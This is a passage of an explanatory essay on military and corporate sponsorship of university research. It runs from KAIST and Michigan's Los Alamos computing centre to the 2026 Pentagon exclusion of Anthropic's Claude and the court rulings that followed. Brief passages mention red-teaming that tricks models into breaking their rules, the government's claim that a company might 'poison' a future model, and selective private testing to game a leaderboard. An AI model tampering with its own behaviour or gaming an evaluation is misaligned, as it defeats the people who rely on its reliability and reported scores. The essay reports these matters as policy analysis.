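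KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. Their demand was narrow, and KAIST could meet it without losing money, whereas refusing would have put at risk the foreign collaboration it depended on. But the centre stayed open and kept its partner. Its planned subjects included command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and object tracking and recognition. The researchers had obtained a promise about one kind of weapon, but KAIST decided whether a given project broke it, and no outside body had the right to inspect the centre's work.

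### Can a committee tell what object tracking is for?

The usual objection to purpose rules is that AI methods have both civilian and military uses, so nobody can tell a project's purpose from its proposal. Object tracking, one of the subjects at KAIST's centre, is a good test of this objection.

A common kind of tracker processes a video frame by frame. In each frame, a detector draws a box around each object. The tracker uses each object's last position and speed to predict where it should be now, then compares the predicted boxes with the new ones. It scores each possible match by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. Then it chooses the set of matches with the best total score. Suppose a car is at pixel 100 and moves 8 pixels per frame. The tracker predicts it will be at 108, finds boxes of the same size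 at 110 and 160, and matches the car to the one at 110. If a lorry then hides the car for ten frames, the tracker looks for it near pixel 190.

A tracking algorithm follows the same steps whether the user wants to count a car or hit it with a missile. The Kalman filter, which many trackers use to make predictions, has both a military and a civilian history. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960 with Air Force support, and it helped navigate the Apollo spacecraft. A committee that saw only the algorithm could not tell what it would be used for.

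But a committee reviews a proposed agreement, which contains much more than an algorithm. Here are three invented proposals that use the same tracker:

| | Traffic study | Open military grant | Missile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | City transport department | Navy's basic research office | Army missile command |
| What the team must deliver | Hourly counts of cars and bicycles | Papers and public code | Software for the missile's onboard computer |
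| Test data | Street cameras | Public videos | Infrared film of armoured vehicles, shot from a diving aircraft |
| Measure of success | Error in the count | Fewer objects lost when they overlap | Share of targets followed until impact |

The purposes of the missile contract and the traffic study are clear. The open grant is harder to judge, and it is the most common kind of Pentagon funding for a campus AI group. The Navy's involvement suggests a military interest, but the deliverables and data do not reveal a particular use. A committee could ask the sponsor why it wants the work. When Stanford students compared professors' proposals with the Army's summaries, they found military reasons for the research that the proposals did not mention.

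The call for proposals may also help a university judge a project's purpose. 防衛省's *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案*, a draft list of subjects for the Japanese fund in 2026, includes AI, the control of multiple drones, high-power lasers, hypersonic technology and medical engineering. The purpose of a tracking proposal is easier to identify if it is listed under drone control than under AI. Even so, the heading shows only what interests the ministry, which may never use the result.

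Sponsors can also make a project's purpose harder to detect. An army that wants to track tanks could ask a university for software that tracks lorries, then adapt it. A defence company could download the code from the open grant and write the missile software without the university. An end-use clause would then keep the university from building the weapon but not stop its research from contributing to one.

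The objection is therefore correct about methods and mostly correct about early research, but wrong about contracts for a particular military product. How much it matters depends on the wording of the rule. A rule against work that could be applied to killing would require the committee to refuse all three tracking proposals, since even the traffic software could help an army. If the rule covered only work whose specific purpose is to kill, the committee would refuse just the missile contract. Under Michigan's 1972 policy, which fell between the two, the test was what was clearly foreseeable. In Birdsall's case, committee members and a researcher knew the same facts but still disagreed about how far off the weapon was.

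### Whose academic freedom?

Some professors would oppose these rules even if a project's purpose were easy to identify, because they think colleagues should not vote on what they may study. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024) records a supporter of the 2024 Bavarian law arguing that a university with a civil clause restricts its own academic freedom, and citing a 2014 resolution by the main German association of university professors. If a majority can refuse missile research on moral grounds, a later majority could use that precedent to refuse work on embryos or nuclear power.

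Supporters of purpose rules reply that academic freedom protects what scholars investigate and publish, but does not entitle them to the university's signature, buildings and name for every contract. A professor whose contract the university refuses can still write about the subject or work on it elsewhere as a consultant. The Fritz Bauer Forum adds that the freedom of research in Germany's constitution allows universities to limit themselves voluntarily.

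That reply works better for a theorist than for an experimenter. Birdsall could not have continued his work without access to Navy ships, so refusing the contract would have ended his research, even if he had remained free to write what he liked. The academic-freedom objection is weaker against a narrow rule. If a university refuses only to deliver weapons software, a vision researcher can still study tracking, publish the results and accept most military grants.

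The Bavarian law also restricted freedom in the other direction. Until the court struck down compulsory cooperation, the ministry could have required a university to work with the armed forces even if its professors objected. The court found that this requirement also violated academic freedom, because the state had no power to impose it. It is hard to defend a professor's freedom to accept a military contract without also defending a colleague's freedom to refuse one. The physicists' pledge protected both freedoms because it bound only those who signed.

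## What happens when a weapons laboratory brings its computers to a university?

The University of Illinois lost an ARPA supercomputer to a NASA centre in California after students learned of its military uses, and the University of Michigan gave up its secret Willow Run Laboratories in 1972. Michigan now plans a computing centre in which Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would have most of the space. Los Alamos would do its own research there as a tenant, so a university rule about professors' contracts would probably not cover that research. The university would also carry most of the financial risk, whereas the federal government carried it in the Cold War cases.

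### The ILLIAC IV leaves Illinois

Daniel Slotnick, an engineer at the University of Illinois, began designing the ILLIAC IV in the mid-1960s with ARPA's money. Most computers of the time did one calculation after another. Slotnick planned 256 processors that would carry out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. To forecast the weather, a program could divide the atmosphere into cells and have the processors calculate changes in many cells at the same time. The same method works for simulating a nuclear explosion. The manufacturer, Burroughs, built only 64 of the processors, and ARPA paid $31 million for the machine, up from an estimated $8 million.

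On January 6, 1970, the student newspaper, the *Daily Illini*, reported that the Pentagon would use the computer for work on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon expected to use about two-thirds of the machine's time. Protests grew that spring, after the United States invaded Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University. On May 9, opponents of the computer held a day of protest called Illiaction.

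In August 1970 a bomb attack on a University of Wisconsin building that housed an Army mathematics centre killed a physicist who had no connection with the Army's work. Illinois then had to consider whether it could protect an expensive military computer. ARPA sent the machine to NASA's Ames Research Center, mainly for security, though accounts differ on whether the university or ARPA pushed harder for the move. Ames stood on a guarded site beside a naval air station and wanted a powerful computer to simulate airflow around aircraft.

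The ILLIAC IV reached Ames in 1972, took about three years to become reliable and ran until 1981. The protesters had gotten the computer off their campus, but ARPA still used it at Ames to process sonar signals for finding submarines. Researchers at other sites could use it over ARPA's computer network, so Illinois could benefit from the machine without housing it.

### Willow Run

Michigan's secret laboratories lasted much longer. In 1946 the federal government sold the university a site for $1 at Willow Run airport, where Ford had built wartime bombers. In return, the university agreed to do military research there. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026), by a Michigan historian who criticises the new centre, describes what followed.

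The Air Force, Army and Navy paid for the work, and most of it was classified. Staff helped develop the BOMARC anti-aircraft missile and built devices that detected people by sound, ground vibration or heat. Some travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the armed forces use this technology.

The university kept Willow Run about fifteen miles from its campus and did not let the staff join the faculty. In 1949 the director complained that the laboratories added nothing to teaching. A committee of science and engineering professors later failed to "agree on any basic justification" for the weapons work, but it recommended keeping the laboratories because the contracts brought in too much money to give up. The BOMARC contract alone was worth $9 million in 1956.

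The committee then tried to bring the laboratories closer to the campus. It set aside $250,000 from a battlefield surveillance contract for professors' basic research. Psychologists presented their studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance operators, and philosophers adapted their work on logic. Pentagon officials called this "painting projects blue". Rohde argues that such grants steered whole fields towards military needs. As at Stanford, it is hard to tell how much the research itself changed.

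The university's regents ended its ties with the Willow Run laboratories in 1972, four years after approving an end-use clause. The laboratories became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, an independent non-profit that continued to develop radar for the military. Rohde calls this a closure and says it neither weakened the university nor made the country more vulnerable. But the staff kept working under a new owner, as the staff of MIT's Draper Laboratory did, so Willow Run is poor evidence of what the country would lose if the research stopped.

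Willow Run's record on civilian benefits is mixed. Rohde reports that military sponsors stopped the lab's staff from sharing remote-sensing methods that could have helped environmental scientists find oil spills and crop disease. But two of its researchers, Emmett Leith and Juris Upatnieks, drew on radar work to develop laser holography and published it openly.

### Two buildings in Ypsilanti Township

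The University of California ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006. The laboratory now proposes to do some of its secret computing on land that belongs to a university 1,200 miles away. According to Rohde, it is running out of space and water for supercomputers at Los Alamos.

The two partners announced the project in December 2024. As Gault (2026) notes in *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*, the university first called it an "AI research facility" and now calls it a "research computing center". The University of Michigan's project page describes two facilities:

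- A federal building of 240,000 square feet, for research that includes classified work.
- An academic building of about 50,000 square feet, for unclassified work whose results researchers will publish.

Los Alamos would therefore have about 83% of the floor space. Its share of the electricity and computing capacity would be closer to 90%, according to *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), an article from the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the project. The university plans to start with 125,000 square feet and expand to no more than 300,000, so the division of space could differ when the centre opens.

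### Who pays the $1.25 billion?

The University of Michigan gives this breakdown:

| Source | Amount (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 300 | 24% |
| State of Michigan | 100 | 8% |
| The university's own contribution | 220 | 18% |
| Financing that the university arranges | 630 | 50% |

The $300 million from Los Alamos is uncertain. The university attributes it on its page to an agreement between the two institutions, but in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026), a Los Alamos spokesperson says that any funding would need a separate agreement and that the classified centre was not in the future budget plans of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that oversees the laboratory. Steven Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said in November that the tenants were not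 investing capital at the start but would help with the costs. The World Socialist Web Site reports that Los Alamos would contribute by paying rent, which the university would use to repay its bonds.

Suppose the university borrowed the whole $630 million on hypothetical terms of 30 years at 5% interest. It would repay about $41 million a year. If Los Alamos paid enough rent to cover this for ten years and then left, the university would still owe about $510 million on a centre built mainly for secret supercomputers. Los Alamos depends on yearly budgets from Congress, so the university would need a long lease with a large penalty for leaving early.

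Rohde compares the $850 million that the university must contribute or arrange with the $699 million it spent on research from its own funds in fiscal year 2025, and concludes that support for Los Alamos will dwarf the university's investment in all other research. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the $850 million is a one-time cost for a building that should last decades, while the university spends money on research every year. Rent may also repay much of the $850 million, and the university's own share, $220 million, is less than a third of the $699 million. But if the rent does not cover the debt, the university will have to pay the difference with money it could spend on other things.

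The federal government bore this risk during the Cold War. ARPA paid for the ILLIAC IV even as its cost nearly quadrupled, so Illinois lost the computer but not an investment of that size. The armed forces paid for research at Willow Run, a site that had cost Michigan a dollar, and Michigan's regents gave up contract income when they ended the arrangement. If a future board wanted Los Alamos to leave Ypsilanti Township, it would have to find another tenant or repay the bonds without the laboratory's rent. Michigan may therefore find it harder to remove Los Alamos than it was to give up Willow Run.

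### What Los Alamos would do there

The university held an open house in the township on January 29, 2026. *The Michigan Daily*, the student newspaper, asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," he replied (*Los Alamos confirms UMich data center*, The Michigan Daily, 2026). *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) reported that the work would include research on plutonium pits, the cores that start a nuclear explosion, and that the two planned computers would need 55 megawatts. Two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed the weapons research by email to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication (Salem, *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*, 2026).

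In a July letter to Debbie Dingell, who represents the area in Congress, the university's president, Grasso (2026), and the director of Los Alamos wrote that research at the centre "could also address needs" of the laboratory's nuclear deterrence mission. By September, Ceccio was more explicit, telling Epperson (2026), for *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*, that the centre's primary purpose would be to continue the classified work Los Alamos already does, including nuclear weapons research.

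The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Instead, Los Alamos and the other weapons laboratories combine computer simulations with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A program can calculate, for example, how an ageing pit would behave when the surrounding explosives compress it. The university calls this work "nuclear stewardship" and presents it as a way to keep existing weapons safe and reliable without live tests.

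Two physicists told Epperson that the programme's purpose had widened. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which began with MIT's 1969 research stoppage, said the programme was now introducing new warhead designs. Stewart Prager of Princeton recalled that the government had originally promised not to use it to develop new capabilities. Ceccio replied that maintaining weapons and designing them were "all a continuum of activities". His answer supports the physicists' concern, because if the university sees no firm line between the two, it cannot assure critics that the laboratory will only maintain old weapons. But simulation lets the United States maintain its arsenal without resuming nuclear tests, which many opponents of nuclear weapons want to avoid.

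### The university's case

The University of Michigan's main argument for the new centre is that its researchers need more computing power. It says they would use the academic building to search for drugs, forecast extreme weather and model the power grid, among other things. One of its examples is an AI tool that analyses brain tissue during surgery and has cut the share of patients left with tumour tissue from one in four to one in 25. Michigan developed that tool without the new centre, so it is weak evidence that the university needs one.

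The size of the academic share matters more. If the university got a tenth of the 50 megawatts planned for the opening, it could power roughly 2,500 to 3,300 AI chips, assuming each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. Few university AI groups have access to that many, but the university has not promised a particular number. A student told the regents before their vote that the university already had three data centres for research.

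The university also argues that working beside Los Alamos would improve its science. The two institutions have published nearly 2,000 papers together, and since 2017 Los Alamos has published more with Michigan than with any other university. The laboratory manages $40 million in research contracts with Michigan, and some people hold posts at both. Ceccio said the partnership helps Michigan's researchers advance the field of high-performance computing. The collaboration grew over decades without a shared site, though joint work on very large machines may be easier when both groups are nearby.

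The university says that the centre will contain no nuclear materials, manufacture nothing and play no part in military operations. In their July letter, Grasso and the director of Los Alamos called modelling "fundamentally different from manufacturing, testing or producing nuclear weapons". These assurances address residents' fears of plutonium in the township, but not the objections of people who oppose helping to design weapons, because design is largely computation.

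The university's other arguments concern the local area. It expects the project to create about 300 union construction jobs, more than 200 permanent research posts and 30 to 50 technical jobs, and a representative of the electricians' union supported the project at the regents' meeting. The university says it will pay for a new electrical substation, take no water from the Huron River and keep about 80% of the 124-acre main site green. It has also committed $5 million over five years to community partnerships. It points out that the township had zoned the land for light industry and once approved an Amazon distribution centre there.

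### The township's opposition

The neighbouring City of Ypsilanti opposed the project in October 2025, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti City Council votes to oppose U-M/Los Alamos Facility* (2025). Ypsilanti Township's board formally opposed it the following spring. Residents feared higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use. The university estimates that the completed centre will use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. In April the local utilities authority imposed a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer service to data centres, but it will expire before construction starts unless the authority extends it.

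Some of the dispute was about location. In a December letter to Dingell, Grasso (2025) acknowledged that township officials preferred the American Center for Mobility, a vehicle-testing ground at Willow Run. Township leaders repeated their preference for Willow Run at a regents' meeting in February 2026. The university studied the old bomber site for months and rejected it because of contamination and complicated property rights. A different site might therefore have satisfied some officials, although the township supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, said in July that Los Alamos belonged on a military base, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township holding U-M/Los Alamos Center update meeting Wednesday* (2026).

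The Graduate Employees' Organization, a union of student workers at the university, objects to the research itself. It circulated a petition against the centre and held a meeting in July. Nathan Kim, a doctoral student and organiser, told Epperson that "it should not be built anywhere" and that the union's campaign was separate from the township's. Using less water for cooling might win over some residents but would not change the union's position.

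In August 2026 the university chose the Textile Road site. On November 19 the regents voted 7 to 1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. Paul Brown, who voted no, had complained that the university had not properly consulted the people most affected. The township said it would sue, according to Samilton's *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). A lawsuit may be difficult because the university is constitutionally autonomous and exempt from local zoning. State legislators have introduced bills to cancel the $100 million grant (Allnutt) and to limit the university's power to buy land without local consent.

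The university plans to finish environmental studies by March 2027 and start building late that year. Its project page lists first operations in 2030, while Giella reported an opening in 2031.

### Who would control the computing time?

Illinois expected its researchers and the Pentagon to share the ILLIAC IV, but Michigan would have separate academic and classified computers. Its professors, students and outside partners could use the academic one for unclassified work, and Ceccio said researchers in many disciplines would be able to propose projects. Foreign students could in principle use it too, though export controls could limit some projects. Only people with security clearances could work on the classified machine. The university has not said how many students will get access, or what share of the computing time each side will have.

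Los Alamos would decide what to run in its own building. Rohde reports that university officials admit they will probably not know what research takes place there. At Willow Run, a committee of officials with clearances reviewed the contracts and the results. Michigan no longer has a security clearance, and even if it got a new one, it would have no automatic right as landlord to inspect Los Alamos's secrets.

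Limits on Pentagon contracts would not apply to Los Alamos, because it belongs to the Energy Department. After the Second World War, Congress put the design of nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, and the Energy Department inherited the job in 1977. The Mansfield Amendment, which applied to Pentagon money, did not cover the weapons laboratories either. A university that refused all Pentagon money today could still house a weapons laboratory's computers. The laboratory's payments would probably not appear in statistics on military funding for university research, because they would be rent rather than research grants.

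The remaining way for the laboratory to influence the university is through people and shared projects. Los Alamos is paying Michigan $15 million over five years for computing research on turbulent plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. The results could help scientists study stars, fusion power or nuclear weapons. Fitch has described a "loop" in which weapons research feeds basic science and basic science feeds weapons research. Rohde fears that this will push Michigan's computing research towards the laboratory's needs. The risk is greatest in computational physics, where joint posts and access to Los Alamos's expertise are valuable. It is smaller across the university, because the laboratory's $40 million portfolio, which may cover several years, is less than 2% of the $2.16 billion Michigan spends on research each year.

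Michigan can still negotiate some protection because it and Los Alamos have not yet signed the agreements that will set the terms. It could ask for a guaranteed minimum of computing time for open research, a public summary of what Los Alamos does there, and rent that continues if the laboratory leaves. Its bargaining position is strongest before it borrows the money and starts to build.

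## What changes when the partner is a frontier AI company?

A frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose models, usually gives a university laboratory less money than the Pentagon does, but it controls the models that the laboratory studies and works with. It can withdraw a model at any time. Companies seldom demand secrecy, but the public can learn less about their funding than about Pentagon grants. The two kinds of sponsor came into conflict in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's model, Claude, from its work and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln told all its researchers with Pentagon funding to stop using it.

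### Cash, credits and access

OpenAI announced its NextGenAI consortium in March 2025 with $50 million for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, the University of Michigan and the California State University system. The total consisted of research grants, money for computing and access to OpenAI's API, which lets programs query its models. An even split would give each institution about $3.3 million.

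Credits for a company's models are worth less to a laboratory than the same sum in cash, because they work only with that company's products and cannot be used to pay a doctoral student. They also cost the company less than their face value. Universities pay AI companies too. In 2025, California State agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT accounts for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. California State belongs to the consortium, and this payment is about a third of what OpenAI had promised to all 15 members.

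Most company programmes are much smaller. These are the terms that companies advertised for four of them:

| Programme | Value to the recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Credits for OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic AI for Science (2025) | Up to $20,000 over six months | Credits for Claude |
| Google Research Scholar Program | Up to $60,000 | Gift to the university for an early-career professor's work |
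| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship (2023) | $150,000 for one year | Half living costs, half research and computing |

A thousand dollars in credits pays for little testing. Suppose a company charges $5 for every million tokens (pieces of words) its model reads and $25 for every million it writes. A test of 10,000 questions, with 500 tokens read and 2,000 written for each, would cost $525. The credits would cover one full run and most of a second, but researchers often need several runs to see how much the answers vary by chance.

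OpenAI's fellowship is an example of how quickly a company can lose interest. The company offered it in December 2023 as part of a $10 million fund for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Five months later, OpenAI dissolved the team behind the fund. ARPA, by contrast, committed in 1971 to funding speech research for five years.

Access can matter more than money. In December 2024 OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply to test its o3 models before release, access that a grant could not have provided. Joint appointments give professors longer access. Yann LeCun taught at New York University for more than a decade while working for Facebook, later Meta. This can keep someone at a university who would otherwise leave for industry, but the professor then has two employers with different publishing rules.

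### Who may publish, and who finds out

A company gift normally comes without deliverables, ownership of inventions or a right to review papers. If the company wants more, it signs a research contract, which typically lets it read drafts for 30 to 90 days, remove its own confidential information and file for patents. The university usually keeps the inventions its people make and gives the company the first chance to license them. Credits for using the company's models are subject to its terms of use, which commonly forbid using a model's answers to develop a competing model.

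| | Open Pentagon grant | Company gift | Company research contract | Model credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Free | Free | Free after a short review | Free, within the terms of use |
| Inventions | University owns; government may use them | University owns | University usually owns; company gets a licence option | Researchers usually keep their results |
| Public record | Recipient, amount and summary in a federal database | Often none | Often none; terms may be confidential | Often none |
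| If the results embarrass the sponsor | It may refuse the next grant | It may refuse the next gift | It may refuse to renew | It may also close the account |

An open Pentagon grant is easier to trace than any of the company arrangements. Universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year to the Education Department, but no such rule covers money from American companies. Papers often acknowledge their sponsors, but readers can't tell from that what the sponsors were promised. The comparison changes when military work is restricted or classified, because a Pentagon official may then forbid publication.

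A confidential contract can also keep the people doing the work from knowing who is funding it. More than 60 mathematicians helped Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, write the problems for a test called FrontierMath. Some of them learned only in December 2024 that OpenAI had funded the test and could see most of the questions and solutions. Epoch said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

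Testing a company's product creates a sharper conflict. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published measurements that made Oracle's database software look slow. Oracle later added a licence clause, which engineers still call the DeWitt clause, forbidding customers to publish such tests without permission. AI companies generally let researchers publish test scores, but their terms restrict activities that safety research may require, such as tricking a model into breaking its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that researchers who did this in good faith risked losing their accounts or being sued, and asked companies to promise not to punish them.

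Company employees have less protection than their academic co-authors. In 2020 Google told employees who had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models to withdraw it or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's work on the ethics of AI, objected and lost her job. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her. Emily Bender of the University of Washington published the paper with her the following year. A professor with a joint appointment could face both the university's and the company's rules over a single paper.

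Meta tried a more protective arrangement for studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election. The outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff controlled the raw data and decided what the academics could look at. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, called this "independence by permission". Researchers who use a closed AI model have the same problem, because they can see its answers but not its training data.

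### Does company money change the research?

Company-funded AI papers tend to be cited more and to cite a narrower range of work, but studies of AI research cannot show that the funding causes either. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

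Companies can choose professors who are already well known, which would produce the same gap in citations even if the funding did not influence the research. The count probably also misses some company support, since authors do not always acknowledge credits or part-time salaries. The growing tendency to cite other company-funded work is better evidence of narrowing, though it could also mean that companies fund people who work on similar subjects.

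*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. The papers mostly emphasized performance and efficiency as justification, and rarely discussed possible harm. Because the sample includes only influential work, it is weak evidence about ordinary laboratories. The study also cannot separate the companies' preferences from those of academics, who valued performance before the companies arrived. Stanford students faced the same difficulty when they studied Pentagon contracts in 1971.

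Evidence that money changes findings is much stronger in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 studies of drug and device research and found that company-sponsored trials were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The difference remained when the trials appeared equally well designed. No similar comparison exists for AI, partly because AI researchers do not register their experiments in advance, as medical researchers usually must.

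A dispute over Chatbot Arena suggests how a company can affect a result without interfering with anyone's paper. Chatbot Arena is a ranking built by researchers at Berkeley, in which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before one release. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the average, and a company that published only that version would keep the advantage at least until new votes came in. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, which companies can use to tune their models.

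Arena's operators rejected much of this and said that any company could test models privately. Many of the critics worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta and OpenAI, so both sides had a stake in the result. But the number of private tests was a matter of fact, and visitors to the site could not see it.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Claude

The Pentagon is a customer of these companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. Defence and intelligence agencies were using a special version of Claude under Anthropic's terms, which let them analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous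 warfare. These prohibitions resembled a university's end-use clause, except that a supplier had written them for its customer.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

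Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, replied that federal law already restricted both uses and that at some level "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Buntz, 2026, *Can your lab still use Claude?*). The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the legal restrictions in writing, but Anthropic thought the wording left loopholes.

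The Pentagon's position that the government should make military decisions is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Amodei accepted this for individual operations and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. If the Pentagon had simply bought another model, the two sides would have had little to argue about in court.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation, which the government had typically used against foreign adversaries, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or interference. Hegseth added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

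The formal notices followed in early March under two laws. In the memorandum that justified them, Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

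### What Nebraska told its researchers

Universities had to work out whether they were "partners" of the military. If so, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a university with one Navy grant from buying Claude for its history department. Amodei read the formal letter much more narrowly in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the label applied to Claude only when a customer used it "as a direct part of" a Pentagon contract.

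Buntz found that in early March, defence contractors and federally funded laboratories were unsure whether using Claude to summarise papers or correct code could endanger their government work. Some stopped new uses of Claude, kept separate accounts and data for each contract, or began testing other models.

Six months later the University of Nebraska–Lincoln chose a broader rule. *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026) told researchers that the Pentagon had prohibited Claude "in connection with DOD funding", but it instructed anyone who had or expected Pentagon funding to stop using any Anthropic platform.

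The three readings would affect invented researchers at the same university as follows, assuming that the university counts as a military partner:

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's announcement | Anthropic's reading | Nebraska's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing sonar data under a Navy contract | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same professor's state-funded study of crop disease | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
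| A colleague's teaching, a year before she plans to apply to the Navy | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A historian with no Pentagon money or plans | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Nebraska's rule is easy to follow, which is its main advantage. A professor who writes software with Claude for the crop study may reuse it in the sonar project without thinking about the rule. The university would be responsible for the mistake and could lose all its Pentagon grants, whereas it loses little by switching to another model. The burden falls on researchers whose other work has nothing to do with the military. Washburn's notice listed the ban beside the Pentagon's rules on foreign organisations, and some universities have also gone further than the law requires in applying those rules.

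The rule may be too broad even for military projects. The laws behind the label concern government purchasing, and an ordinary research grant is not a purchase. One of these laws, as the Pentagon's regulations apply it, also does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. A professor who uses Claude to tidy the code for an openly published Navy paper is doing something very different from installing it in a weapons system. But a contracts office has little reason to argue this point with a sponsor.

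### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each law in a different court, as the laws required. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in her case defines the risk as one in which an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not meet this definition, that the government had punished the company for criticising official policy, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first.

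Lin relied on Anthropic's evidence about how Claude works, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a version, Anthropic cannot see the questions put to it, change it or shut it down. The government dropped its earlier warning that the company might disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin also pointed out that, the day after the formal determination, Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage its model.

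On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one indefinitely.

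Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean a deceptive act because it appeared in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that Congress had not meant to cover a company that stated its restrictions openly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain.

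The difference between the laws explains why one label was blocked and the other stayed in place, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected a contract term. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came in the same weeks, so the timing fits either explanation. However, Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, which favours Lin's view that speech played a part.

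Under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon may now keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's order blocks the other label, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and the presidential directive as applied by the agencies she named. No order still in force therefore forbids a university with Pentagon money from using Claude for unrelated work, although Nebraska's own instruction does. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably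 agree to a rehearing.

### Depending on one company's model

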